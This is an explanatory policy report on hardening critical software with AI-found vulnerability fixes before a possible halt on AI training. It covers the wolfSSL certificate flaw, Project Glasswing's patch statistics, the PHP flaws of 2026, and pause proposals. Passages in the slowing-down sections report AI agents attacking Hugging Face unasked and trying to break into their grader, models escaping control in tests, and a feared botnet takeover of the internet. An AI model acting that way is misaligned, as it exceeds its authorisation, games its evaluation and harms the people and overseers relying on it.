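# Hardening critical software with AI before a halt on AI training triggered by cyber capability

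## Software flaws, patches and what a training halt would stop

Some mistakes in software, called vulnerabilities or flaws, let a person make a program do what its owner forbids, such as hand over private messages or accept a stranger as its administrator. For decades, finding one took skilled people a lot of work. AI models have made it much easier. wolfSSL (2026), a company that maintains widely used security code, noticed a rise in the number of genuine flaws being found around the autumn of 2025 and attributes it to AI. One of its releases from that period fixed 8 catalogued flaws, and the release two versions later, in April 2026, fixed 22.

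Two proposals respond to this change. One is to use today's models to find flaws in the world's critical software, and then fix them. Critical software here means code that is widely used or runs essential services, and whose failure would harm many people. The other proposal is to stop training more capable models once they become too dangerous at hacking. The plan discussed here combines the two, with a hardening sprint followed by a halt. Whether it works depends on how flaws come to light and how repairs reach users. One case from the spring of 2026 shows most of the steps.

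### One flaw, from discovery to repair

The company's main product, also called wolfSSL, is a cryptography library, code that other programs use to encrypt connections and check who is at the other end. Billions of devices use it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the AI developer's effort to secure important software with its own models. wolfSSL says the library has around two million lines of code. It tests the code with automatic analysis, fuzzing (feeding a program malformed input to see what breaks), outside reviewers and its own AI tools.

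In March 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL that all of this had missed. When a device connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a digital document that identifies the server and is signed by an authority the device trusts. wolfSSL left out some of the checks on these signatures, so an attacker could forge a certificate and run a fake bank or email site that looked genuine to visitors. Mythos Preview also built an exploit, which is working code or a series of steps that uses a vulnerability to attack a system.

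*ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, Anthropic's public record of the finding, shows that Anthropic logged the flaw on 26 March and reported it to wolfSSL, which acknowledged it the same day. At that point the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no fix yet, whether or not the software's maker knows about it. Anthropic kept the report private. It describes an industry custom in which the finder publishes 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. The delay gives users time to update before attackers learn the details.

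Security staff use severity ratings to decide what to repair first, and the ratings for this flaw diverged. It is numbered CVE-2026-5194 in the CVE system, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Its entry there, MITRE's *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026), gives it a score of 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. Debian's *CVE-2026-5194*, the page on the same flaw from a large Linux distribution, lists it as a "Minor issue" without giving a reason. Part of the explanation may be that exposure depends on how a program uses the library. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5194* gives the example of MariaDB, a database program that comes bundled with wolfSSL code. Red Hat builds its version with a different library, so the flaw does not affect it. A severity score reflects what an attacker could do where the vulnerable code runs, but not how many systems run it in that way, so a sprint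 that worked down a list of scores would sometimes work on the wrong systems.

A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. wolfSSL lists the time to fix this one as one day. Version 5.9.1, which contained the patch, came out on 8 April, thirteen days after the report. The catalogue entry followed on 9 April, and on 13 April the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued a public advisory urging users to update. Users learn from an advisory that they need the patch, but attackers can read it too. The catalogue entry also links to the code change, so anyone can compare the old version with the new. Anthropic did not publish its own analysis until 2 June.

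None of this protected anyone who had not installed the new version. The patch gap, the time between a patch becoming public and its installation on the systems that need it, was long in this case. On 21 May, six weeks after the release, Debian still listed three of its releases as vulnerable, and only its testing and unstable branches had the fix. At the end of that month Ubuntu, another Linux distribution, listed its releases from 20.04 to 26.04 as needing evaluation. Devices can take longer still. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* describes household appliances and industrial equipment that owners rarely update and sometimes cannot modify. The delay may have done no harm in this instance, since the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation by 21 April. But that record covers only the first two weeks after the patch, and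 only attacks that somebody noticed.

### Why one search serves attacker and defender

Defenders and attackers both start by reading the library's code, guessing where it might fail and testing the guess. Both also have a use for an exploit, which a defender can use to confirm that the flaw is real and an attacker can use against the library's users. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, therefore calls cyber capability dual-use, meaning that it serves both attack and defence. For this reason, Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

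After finding a flaw, a defender has to report it, write a patch that breaks nothing else and wait for users to install it. An attacker can exploit a flaw immediately, and needs only one that defenders have missed or not yet patched. But software makers have the advantage of being able to search new code before they release it, so they can remove flaws before any user is exposed to them.

Whoever finds a flaw can't assume that nobody else has found it. The security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public findings and counted 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. If defenders independently find the same flaws, attackers presumably do too. wolfSSL goes further, writing that "the other side already has" adopted AI-powered searching. The company offers no evidence, though it would be surprising if the claim were false.

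### The sprint, the trigger and the halt

A hardening sprint is a short, concentrated effort to find and remove flaws in critical software with existing AI models. It can only deal with findable flaws, meaning the vulnerabilities that a particular model can find with the tools and computing budget it has. The tools greatly affect what a model can find. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, divides its work and checks its results. Anthropic offers customers' security teams a harness that helps the model map a codebase, start subordinate agents to scan it, sort their findings and write reports.

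The trigger is the measured level of offensive cyber capability at which the halt begins. AI companies already set such levels for their own models, and the Frontier Model Forum has collected them. OpenAI's highest level, "Critical", covers a model that, when given tools, can find zero-days and build working exploits for them in many well-defended real systems without human help. Under the companies' frameworks, when a model reaches a threshold, its developer tests it further, strengthens safeguards and in some cases restricts further development or release. Each company applies its framework to itself. The plan's trigger has a much heavier consequence, a halt on training that applies to everyone.

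The halt is a binding stop on training AI models more capable than those that exist. Unless its terms say otherwise, people may keep using the models they have.

Existing models would keep working after a halt on training, and they can already find serious software flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and alter its parameters.

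Harnesses can improve after the halt, because improving them takes engineering but no new model. An attacker with more money can also run the same model for longer and over more code. Human hackers carry on as before. *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the release notes of the version that repaired the certificate flaw. The notes credit Anthropic and a partner firm with many of the findings, but they also credit a number of individuals and researchers at the Korea Institute of Energy Technology, who found several serious flaws. The notes do not record whether the researchers and individuals used AI.

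The definition also lets developers who are behind catch up, because it stops only the training of models more capable than those that exist. Anthropic expected in May 2026 that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. Limiting such models to a few developers would require a more intrusive rule that also forbids catching up.

The wolfSSL case suggests that stopping the training of better models might make much of a difference. The company was already spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with Opus and other models, and none of them found what Mythos Preview did. This is not a controlled comparison, since Anthropic may have used a better harness or a larger budget. *Schneier on Security* describes Mythos Preview as a real but incremental step and leaves open whether models from a month or a year earlier could have found the same flaws. If the set of findable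 flaws depends mostly on the model, a halt would roughly freeze that set, and defenders could work through it. But if better harnesses and more computing time matter more, the set would keep growing after the halt, and attackers would keep finding flaws that defenders could not have found during the sprint.

### The plan as an argument

The case for sprinting and then halting has five premises.

1. Maintainers can fix the findable flaws that matter most, and users can install the patches, before the halt begins.
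2. The improvement lasts as programmers go on changing the code.
3. The hardened software withstands what attackers can do after the halt with existing models, better harnesses, more computing time and their own skill.
4. The sprint does not itself build the capability that the halt is meant to stop.
5. The halt follows when capability reaches the trigger.

If all five are true, critical software will be well patched when the halt begins, and no stronger model will arrive to expose the flaws that the patches missed. This conclusion depends on all five being true.

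If flaws are still unpatched when the halt begins, attackers can exploit them with the models they already have. wolfSSL is a favourable case because it fixed its flaw in a day. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects and knew of patches for 629.

Repairs made in time can still lose their value through code churn, the rate at which programmers add to or rewrite software. wolfSSL's list of known vulnerabilities includes a later certificate flaw, CVE-2026-11310, which a code change introduced after version 5.8.2. It affects versions 5.8.4 to 5.9.1, the last of which repaired the flaw Mythos Preview found.

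The premise about attackers is separate from both of these. Even if maintainers patched every flaw the sprint found and introduced no new ones, a patient attacker with a better harness might still find a flaw the sprint missed.

The sprint might also shorten the time left for repairs. It gives developers an incentive to make models good at finding flaws, and it produces tools, test results and experience that could help them train the next model. If those gains are large, models will reach the dangerous capability sooner.

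If no halt comes, the sprint gives defenders only a head start. A stronger model will find flaws that today's models cannot, much as Mythos Preview did in a library that Opus had already searched, and the repair work will begin again under worse conditions. The sprint would still have some value, because attackers cannot exploit a flaw that users have patched, whatever happens to AI training. The combined plan depends on all five premises, but the sprint alone does not.

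All five premises must hold together, which may be unlikely even if each looks likely on its own. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be about 33 per cent. They are not independent, partly because the length of the sprint affects more than one of them. A longer sprint gives maintainers more time to write patches and users more time to install them. If training continues in the meantime, it also gives developers more time to build more capable models, and governments and companies more time to change their minds about halting.

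## Who has proposed hardening first, slowing down first, or both

Nobody appears to have published the whole plan, with a hardening sprint, a measured trigger for the halt and an end date. Different people have proposed parts of it. Some want to harden software while AI development continues, and others want to slow development to gain time or to halt it before doing anything else. An essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith comes closest to combining the parts, though it is about the safety of advanced AI in general.

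### Hardening while development continues

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, set out a fairly detailed hardening programme in *Operation Patchlight* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. Brundage argues that markets neglect the people who maintain open-source code, which anyone may use and modify. By one estimate he cites, 70 per cent of the code in commercial use comes from open-source libraries, but each user can leave it to others to look for flaws. Markets also neglect the administrators who keep hospitals and power plants running, who often work alone or in small teams, because security vendors prefer richer customers. Hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply a critical security update to their equipment.

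Brundage wants the US government to get AI companies to promise key open-source maintainers early access to each new generation of models, free or at low cost. Because many maintainers would have no time to use it, the government and philanthropists would also pay non-profit organisations to work out which projects matter most, run long AI searches for flaws in them, generate patches, and have people check both the flaws and the patches. He proposes $100 million for the rest of 2025, $300 million for 2026 and $1 billion for 2027. Alpha-Omega, an existing fund for this kind of work, has had a few million dollars.

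Another $1 billion would fund grants to developers of AI tools for the administrators. These tools would work over email and chat like a colleague, warn when a new patch will conflict with something on the hospital's network, and suggest edits to prevent the conflict. This brings the direct funding to $2.4 billion over three years. AI companies would add at least $1 billion a year in free or cheap use of their models for five years.

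This is quite a good design for the sprint, because it begins with the code that most other software depends on and pays for installing patches as well as finding flaws. But Brundage doesn't intend it to end in a halt. He expects both halves of the programme to become more effective as models improve, and he describes a gradual approach to "cyberdefense dominance", in which attacks become too expensive first for weak attackers and eventually for strong ones. He also suggests rewarding AI companies that take part with faster approval of data centre sites, which would help them train the more capable models that a halt would forbid. Adding a halt to IFP's programme would mean dropping that reward and accepting that defenders would get no better models after the halt began. The money for maintainers and administrators would be just as useful with or without a halt.

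The US government has taken some steps in this direction. The executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a voluntary review of AI models before release and a Treasury-led clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, would build on the order. CSIS wants the executive branch to set priorities for repair and share security guidelines, and Congress to require, or at least strongly encourage, a thorough examination of government and civilian networks. It also wants Congress to fund work in places that can't afford it, such as open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. None of these measures restrains training. Developers can decline the review, and a model's training is largely over by the time it is ready for review.

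*Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026), from the policy research institute RAND, proposes a series of technical meetings in cycles of four to six weeks. Practitioners from different sectors would examine what AI can currently do in analysing code, review the findings of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, OpenAI's Daybreak and similar programmes, and write guidance for infrastructure operators who want to start assessing their own software. Short cycles make sense when models change every few months, because advice on how to use them goes out of date. But each cycle would produce only guidance, and operators would still have to find and repair the flaws. RAND does not tie the start or end of the series to how capable new models become.

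### Delaying access to a model

Programmes like Glasswing are staged releases, in which a developer gives a new model to selected users before everyone else. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, describes Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as attempts to give defenders a head start before malicious hackers obtain models of the same strength. A staged release delays wider access to a model that already exists, but the developer can keep training the next one, which a halt would forbid.

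The head start from a staged release ends when somebody else trains a comparable model or gains access to the restricted one. Just Security reports that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American frontier models within months, partly by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). It also reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through a company that supplies Anthropic.

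Governments can also restrict access. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. An order that broad blocks defenders as well as attackers. Under such an order, the Korean researchers who found flaws in wolfSSL could not have used those models to look for more.

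Staged release and a halt are compatible, and the sprint would probably need staged release to work. But a halt would not preserve the head start, because it would still let slower developers catch up with the best existing model.

### Slowing down to gain time

Richard Moore, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, wants AI development slowed while governments and businesses deal with the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. He said at the Risk Live conference that the world has to find a way of "slowing things down just enough", according to *Former MI6 chief urges AI slowdown*, a report on the finance site Risk.net. He also said that OpenAI is already in the same position as Anthropic, and that Chinese developers will be.

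In Moore's version, the repairs and the slowdown happen at the same time. Under the sprint-then-halt plan, training continues during the repairs and stops afterwards. Moore's order gives defenders more time before a stronger model arrives, but somebody has to impose the slowdown at the start, when governments and companies have seen less of the danger. Sprinting first delays the hardest political step, but models keep improving while maintainers are still writing patches.

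The best-known call to slow down comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which also runs a hardening programme. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that two things changed his mind. The first is that AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement), which has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned with its developers' intentions, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

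Cyberattacks are a large part of what Amodei fears, but cyber defence is much less prominent in his plans for the extra time. He writes that an extra year or two, if developers used it to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the uses he gives for the time: running the laboratories better, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and more testing. The list does not include repairing the world's software. Amodei's remedy would make the swarm less likely to attack. His fears are also a good argument for a hardening sprint, which would make computers harder for the swarm or a human criminal to hijack.

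Amodei's remedy has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each AI company with access much like an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to allowing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that they would need an exemption from US antitrust law even to discuss this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes his four ascending levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He would have companies move on once they have taken adequate time to make their models safe and the evaluators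 have confirmed it.

He went further in November but still did not call for a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

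Anthropic nevertheless postponed the pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary that reproduces Amodei's announcement, the company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also held back general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. The postponement is a small, voluntary and temporary halt, whereas holding back general releases is a form of staged release, which limits who may use a model once it exists.

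Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", given that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison reflects the competitive disadvantage to Anthropic, and the gain in safety may be far smaller. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

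A rule about how companies use new models does better in the same calculations. Anthropic now keeps each new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Lifland expects that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which would delay it by about two months. These estimates are medians of wide distributions, and they come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. But the reasoning behind the low figure for pretraining is plausible. If researchers keep improving their methods while training is paused, they will quickly recover much of the lost progress when it resumes. A temporary halt that covered only training would then give maintainers less time than its length suggests.

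### Halting before anything else

Lifland would start by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and the two countries would then negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Otherwise the restraint would last until people knew with high confidence how to build very powerful AI safely. He expects that to take many years, so he doesn't think the United States can rely on its lead over China. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes one form the agreement could take.

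*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the amount of computation used to train AI and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would track AI chips and check their use. People would keep access to today's safe AI applications. The agreement would last until AI development could go ahead without catastrophic risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

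The draft supplies much of what the halt in the combined plan needs, including which countries would lead it and how compliance would be checked. Checking is difficult. The New Indian Express compares Amodei's proposed speed limit on self-improvement with the arms-control treaties he offers as a model. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check the chips directly, which would resolve the technical objection if governments let the inspectors in.

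The draft also raises a problem for sprinting first. If existing AI stays in use, maintainers could do all their hardening after the halt begins, without new models arriving while they work. A sprint before the halt therefore needs another justification. One possibility is that governments will not agree to a halt until they have seen more of the danger, so maintainers might as well harden software in the meantime. Another is that training should continue a little longer to give defenders a better model to search for flaws with, though this reason is weaker because attackers may get that model too.

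Senator Bernie Sanders asked for an AI pause in a letter to the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the summer of 2026. Londoño (2026) summarises and replies to the letter in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. According to Londoño, Sanders based his case on incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped control during testing, and on Stanford researchers' use of AI to help create new viruses. Londoño does not mention any condition for ending the pause.

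He answers that the Anthropic and Meta incidents were human error. The testers had accidentally given the models access to the internet, and the models treated the real systems they found there as part of the exercise. He takes the attack on Hugging Face more seriously, but thinks defenders learned from it about weaknesses they had not suspected. He adds that the viruses attack bacteria and might help treat drug-resistant infections.

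Londoño's main argument is that a pause would let attackers catch up. He writes that defenders need the best models to stay ahead, because attackers can make up for a somewhat weaker model with more human labour. This is a reasonable objection to a pause that begins before defenders have used their lead. It has less force against a halt that follows a successful sprint, because attackers who caught up would be searching code that defenders had already searched with the same model. Even after a sprint, though, attackers could still use more human labour to make up for a weaker model.

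PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a halt on the training of the most powerful models, complains that the hardening programmes repair damage the AI laboratories themselves caused. Taken literally, this is only partly true. The error in wolfSSL's certificate checks was there before Anthropic's model found it, and AI companies are not responsible for decades of mistakes in other software. But they have made such mistakes much easier to find, and volunteers who maintain free software now have to deal with the reports.

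Amodei's second essay comes closest to a reply from a laboratory. He argues that many organisations can build powerful AI, so the size of the risk depends on how carefully they do it, and that the same systems are likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. This is a good answer if somebody else would have built an equally strong model at about the same time, but a worse one if Anthropic brought the date forward. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

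PauseAI's charge bears on who should pay for hardening, since maintainers have to repair the flaws whoever is to blame. In IFP's programme, the $2.4 billion of direct funding could come from any mix of government, philanthropy and industry. The companies would contribute a further $1 billion a year, but this would cost them much less because it counts the use of their models at the price they charge customers. If PauseAI is even partly right, the companies should probably pay more.

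### Using AI first and restraining it afterwards

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) contains the general idea behind sprinting and then halting. He argues that people should use AI labour to make AI safer, including by developing safe systems, measuring how dangerous systems are, and restraining their capabilities when necessary. There may be a range of capability, which he calls a "sweet spot", where AI systems can help a great deal with this work but can't yet overpower humanity. Restraint can keep the world in that range for longer, so more of the work gets done.

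The sprint and the halt apply this idea to software. Hardening might widen the range, because a model that could take over today's computers might fail against better-defended ones. But Carlsmith is worried about AI systems that seize power, and a test of hacking skill is much narrower than that.

An AI system could be very helpful with alignment research long before it could overpower anyone. But the skill of finding software flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders, so there may be hardly any level of capability at which a model is very useful to maintainers and harmless to their users. The best time for the sprint, if there is one, is a period when defenders have the model and attackers don't, and it must last long enough for patches to reach users.

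The timescales in these proposals differ widely. Brundage spread his proposed funding over three years, while in September 2026 Amodei thought a swarm able to take over the internet might be only 6 to 12 months away. Someone writing the combined plan could take most of the sprint from Brundage and most of the halt from Scher and colleagues, but would still have to choose a trigger and show that the repairs could be finished before models reached it.

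## Whether the flaws can be found, fixed and patched in time

A hardening sprint is finished when critical systems no longer contain the flaws it set out to remove. A model has to find each flaw, and somebody has to confirm that it is real. The software's maintainers then have to write and release a patch, and users have to install it. AI companies mostly announce how many flaws their models have found, which covers only the first step.

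A sprint does not have to remove every flaw. Hackaday's weekly column *This Week In Security* (2026) cites a count by the journalist Brian Krebs. Roughly 95,000 flaws entered the public catalogue in 2026 up to mid-November, but only around 200 of them are on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Defenders can't limit the sprint to those flaws, because they don't know in advance which ones will end up on the list, and it includes only flaws whose use in an attack somebody noticed. Attackers who can build exploits more easily will probably also use more of the flaws they now ignore. A realistic aim for the sprint is to get patches installed for the serious flaws in code that many people depend on, starting with systems that attackers can reach from the internet.

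### Project Glasswing's figures

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving about 50 organisations Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) names Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft among them. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Many provide power, water, healthcare or communications, or maintain code that other organisations rely on. These are sensible places to start, since Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

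The partners' results are mostly private, but Anthropic has also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes running totals. The table gives Anthropic's figures for how far the more serious findings had got by 22 May.

| Stage | Flaws | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rates the flaw high or critical | 6,202 | – |
| A security firm or Anthropic assesses it | 1,752 | 28% |
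| The assessor finds that it is real | 1,587 | 91% |
| The assessor agrees that it is high or critical | 1,094 | 69% |
| Anthropic reports it to the maintainers | about 530 | 48% |
| The maintainers patch it | 75 | 14% |

The patched flaws come to 1.2 per cent of those in the first row. Most of the drop comes from the 4,450 findings that nobody had yet looked at, rather than from mistakes by the model. Nine in ten of the findings that people had looked at were real. Anthropic calculates that if the rest were equally good, the total would include nearly 3,900 flaws of high or critical severity, of which the 75 patches would cover about 2 per cent.

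The rows are not strict subsets of one another, so the last two percentages are rough. Anthropic had reported 530 flaws and was waiting to report another 827 that it had confirmed, a total of 1,357, which is more than the 1,094 in the row above. This is partly because some maintainers ask Anthropic to send findings without checking them first. Mythos Preview rated 175 of these unchecked findings high or critical, and the 530 appear to include them. Assessors may also have raised the severity of some flaws that the model had rated lower. Without the 175, the share reported falls from 48 per cent to about 32 per cent.

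Anthropic expected the number of patches to rise, because most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days. It also thought it was missing some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to scan the code with Claude to find the fix. But it conceded that the number was also low because its reports were going to maintainers who already had too many. The security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

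On 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, or 6 per cent. By 2 November, when the 90 days had run out for those flaws, it had made 5,087 reports and knew of 629 patches, or 12 per cent. The share had doubled, but the number of reports without a known patch had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over that period Anthropic's count of reports grew by about 21 a day and its count of patches by about 3 a day. At that pace maintainers would need nearly four years to deal with the outstanding reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. To finish within a year they would have to work about four times as fast.

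This calculation probably overstates the size of the job. Some of the outstanding reports describe minor flaws, and others will turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's count may also miss some patches. But Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, and notes that this does not guarantee that many people have installed it.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its findings, which hides most details of each one until its disclosure period ends. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November and found only 217 flaws marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Since his previous count in September, Anthropic had added 4,613 entries and marked 15 as fixed. Some of the difference between 217 and Anthropic's figure of 629 may be patches whose details are still secret, and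 outsiders cannot yet verify the higher figure.

### Confirming and fixing

By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and the six security firms that check them had reviewed 6,376. The firms try to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. This work is slow and requires skilled people, and Anthropic calls it the "rate limiting step" in its process.

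One workaround is to let maintainers do the checking. In October Anthropic released OSS Scanner, a tool that lets them request a search of their project and sort through the results. It has also sent thousands of unchecked findings to maintainers who asked for them, and these now make up nearly two-thirds of all the findings it has reported. But this moves the work to people who have less time for it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and he had confirmed only six, all of low severity. Anthropic's firms, by contrast, found that 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed were real. Curl is only one project, and the firms count a flaw as real even if the maintainers see no need to fix it. Still, Stenberg's experience suggests that the firms' rate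 is a poor guide to how useful a batch of reports will be to a maintainer.

Some reports also repeat one another. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the total number of reports fell between October and November because many findings Anthropic had already sent to maintainers duplicated its other findings. Anthropic no longer counts these duplicates, but someone may have had to read each one.

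Paying people to help seems to work better. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes how the foundation, which supports the programming language PHP, used a grant from the Alpha-Omega fund to hire a security engineer to search the many packages that PHP programmers share. The engineer prepares a small demonstration of each suspected flaw, and the package's maintainers, who know the code, decide whether it matters and how to disclose it. In the first month nearly everyone was supportive, and only one maintainer reacted badly. This is the engineer's own account of a short period, but the arrangement is close to what Brundage proposed to fund on a much larger scale.

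Maintainers can patch a flaw fairly quickly once they have a good report. Anthropic says flaws of high or critical severity take an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably leaves out unpatched flaws, which were the great majority when Anthropic published it. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly so that they have time to design patches.

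Companies that fix their own code move much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, customers used it with an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is about 100 a day, compared with 3 a day for the open-source reports. The comparison is loose because Anthropic does not say how serious these flaws were or how many companies took part. Anthropic's plausible explanation is that a company's programmers can change their own code without waiting for a volunteer or going through a disclosure process. According to Hackaday's column, Microsoft averaged around 100 security fixes a month in 2025 and released more than 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November. Programmers could probably write patches quite quickly in a sprint limited to large companies' products. But those products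 contain a lot of open-source code, so the companies would have a good reason to lend programmers to the volunteers.

### Testing and installing

More patches mean more work for administrators, who test patches before installing them because a faulty one can stop a hospital or a bank from working. In April 2026, a Microsoft security update could make Windows servers that check employees' logins restart repeatedly, and Microsoft had to issue emergency corrections. An administrator who has been through that will be reluctant to install 1,400 fixes on the day they arrive.

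Installation times vary enormously. Web browsers, which update themselves, are among the fastest. In October somebody discovered that eMudhra, an Indian company whose certificates browsers trusted, had created some of its secret keys so badly that anyone could work them out. Hackaday reports that Chrome blocked the affected certificates within two hours and Mozilla in under three. The hospitals in Brundage's proposal are among the slowest, averaging 491 days. CISA sometimes gives US federal agencies a deadline, and in November it allowed them three days to patch a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. But a deadline doesn't show how long patching actually took, and CISA's doesn't bind schools or local water companies.

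Some systems take even longer than the hospitals, because nobody makes a patch for the version they run. Nearly 73 per cent of PHP installations use versions the project no longer supports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). Their owners have to move to a newer version, which may break the programs they run on it, or find a company that adapts patches to old versions. The problem is often worse for industrial equipment and household devices, since some of them run for 20 years and their owners forget that they contain software. Copies of a program can also be hard to find. When Oracle and the OpenJDK project fixed a serious flaw in the Java runtime (the software that runs Java programs) on 17 November, Hackaday noted that the usual scanners would miss it. Administrators had to replace the runtime everywhere it was installed,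 including inside every application packaged with its own copy.

### The PHP flaws of autumn 2026

About 71 per cent of websites run on PHP. The foundation that maintains it has one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time. In October it had to fix two of the most serious flaws in the language's history, and something went wrong at every step from discovery to installation.

*PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, draws on the PHP project's own account. In 2024 a developer working for the project noticed signs of the first flaw while fixing problems that an outside audit had found. Nobody could see how an attacker would use it. The work stalled because each proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs, and the developers could not agree on which to use. The project now calls this an organisational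 failure.

In the summer of 2026 the security company Calif began another audit. On 11 August one of its researchers reported that an attacker could use the old problem to run code on a web server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Another company, Wiz, found a further route on 24 August, and OpenAI found one more on 18 September. The researchers used AI tools, including Claude Mythos and a tool from Daybreak, OpenAI's counterpart to Glasswing. In Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Wiz's researchers say the attack was at the edge of what people could have worked out unaided, and that AI made it much easier.

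The project gave the problem top priority from 11 August but still took 71 days to release a fix. wolfSSL had needed one day for its certificate flaw. The PHP flaws were in basic parts of the language, such as the way it manages memory, where a change can slow down or break other people's software. Since July the developers had also been dealing with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

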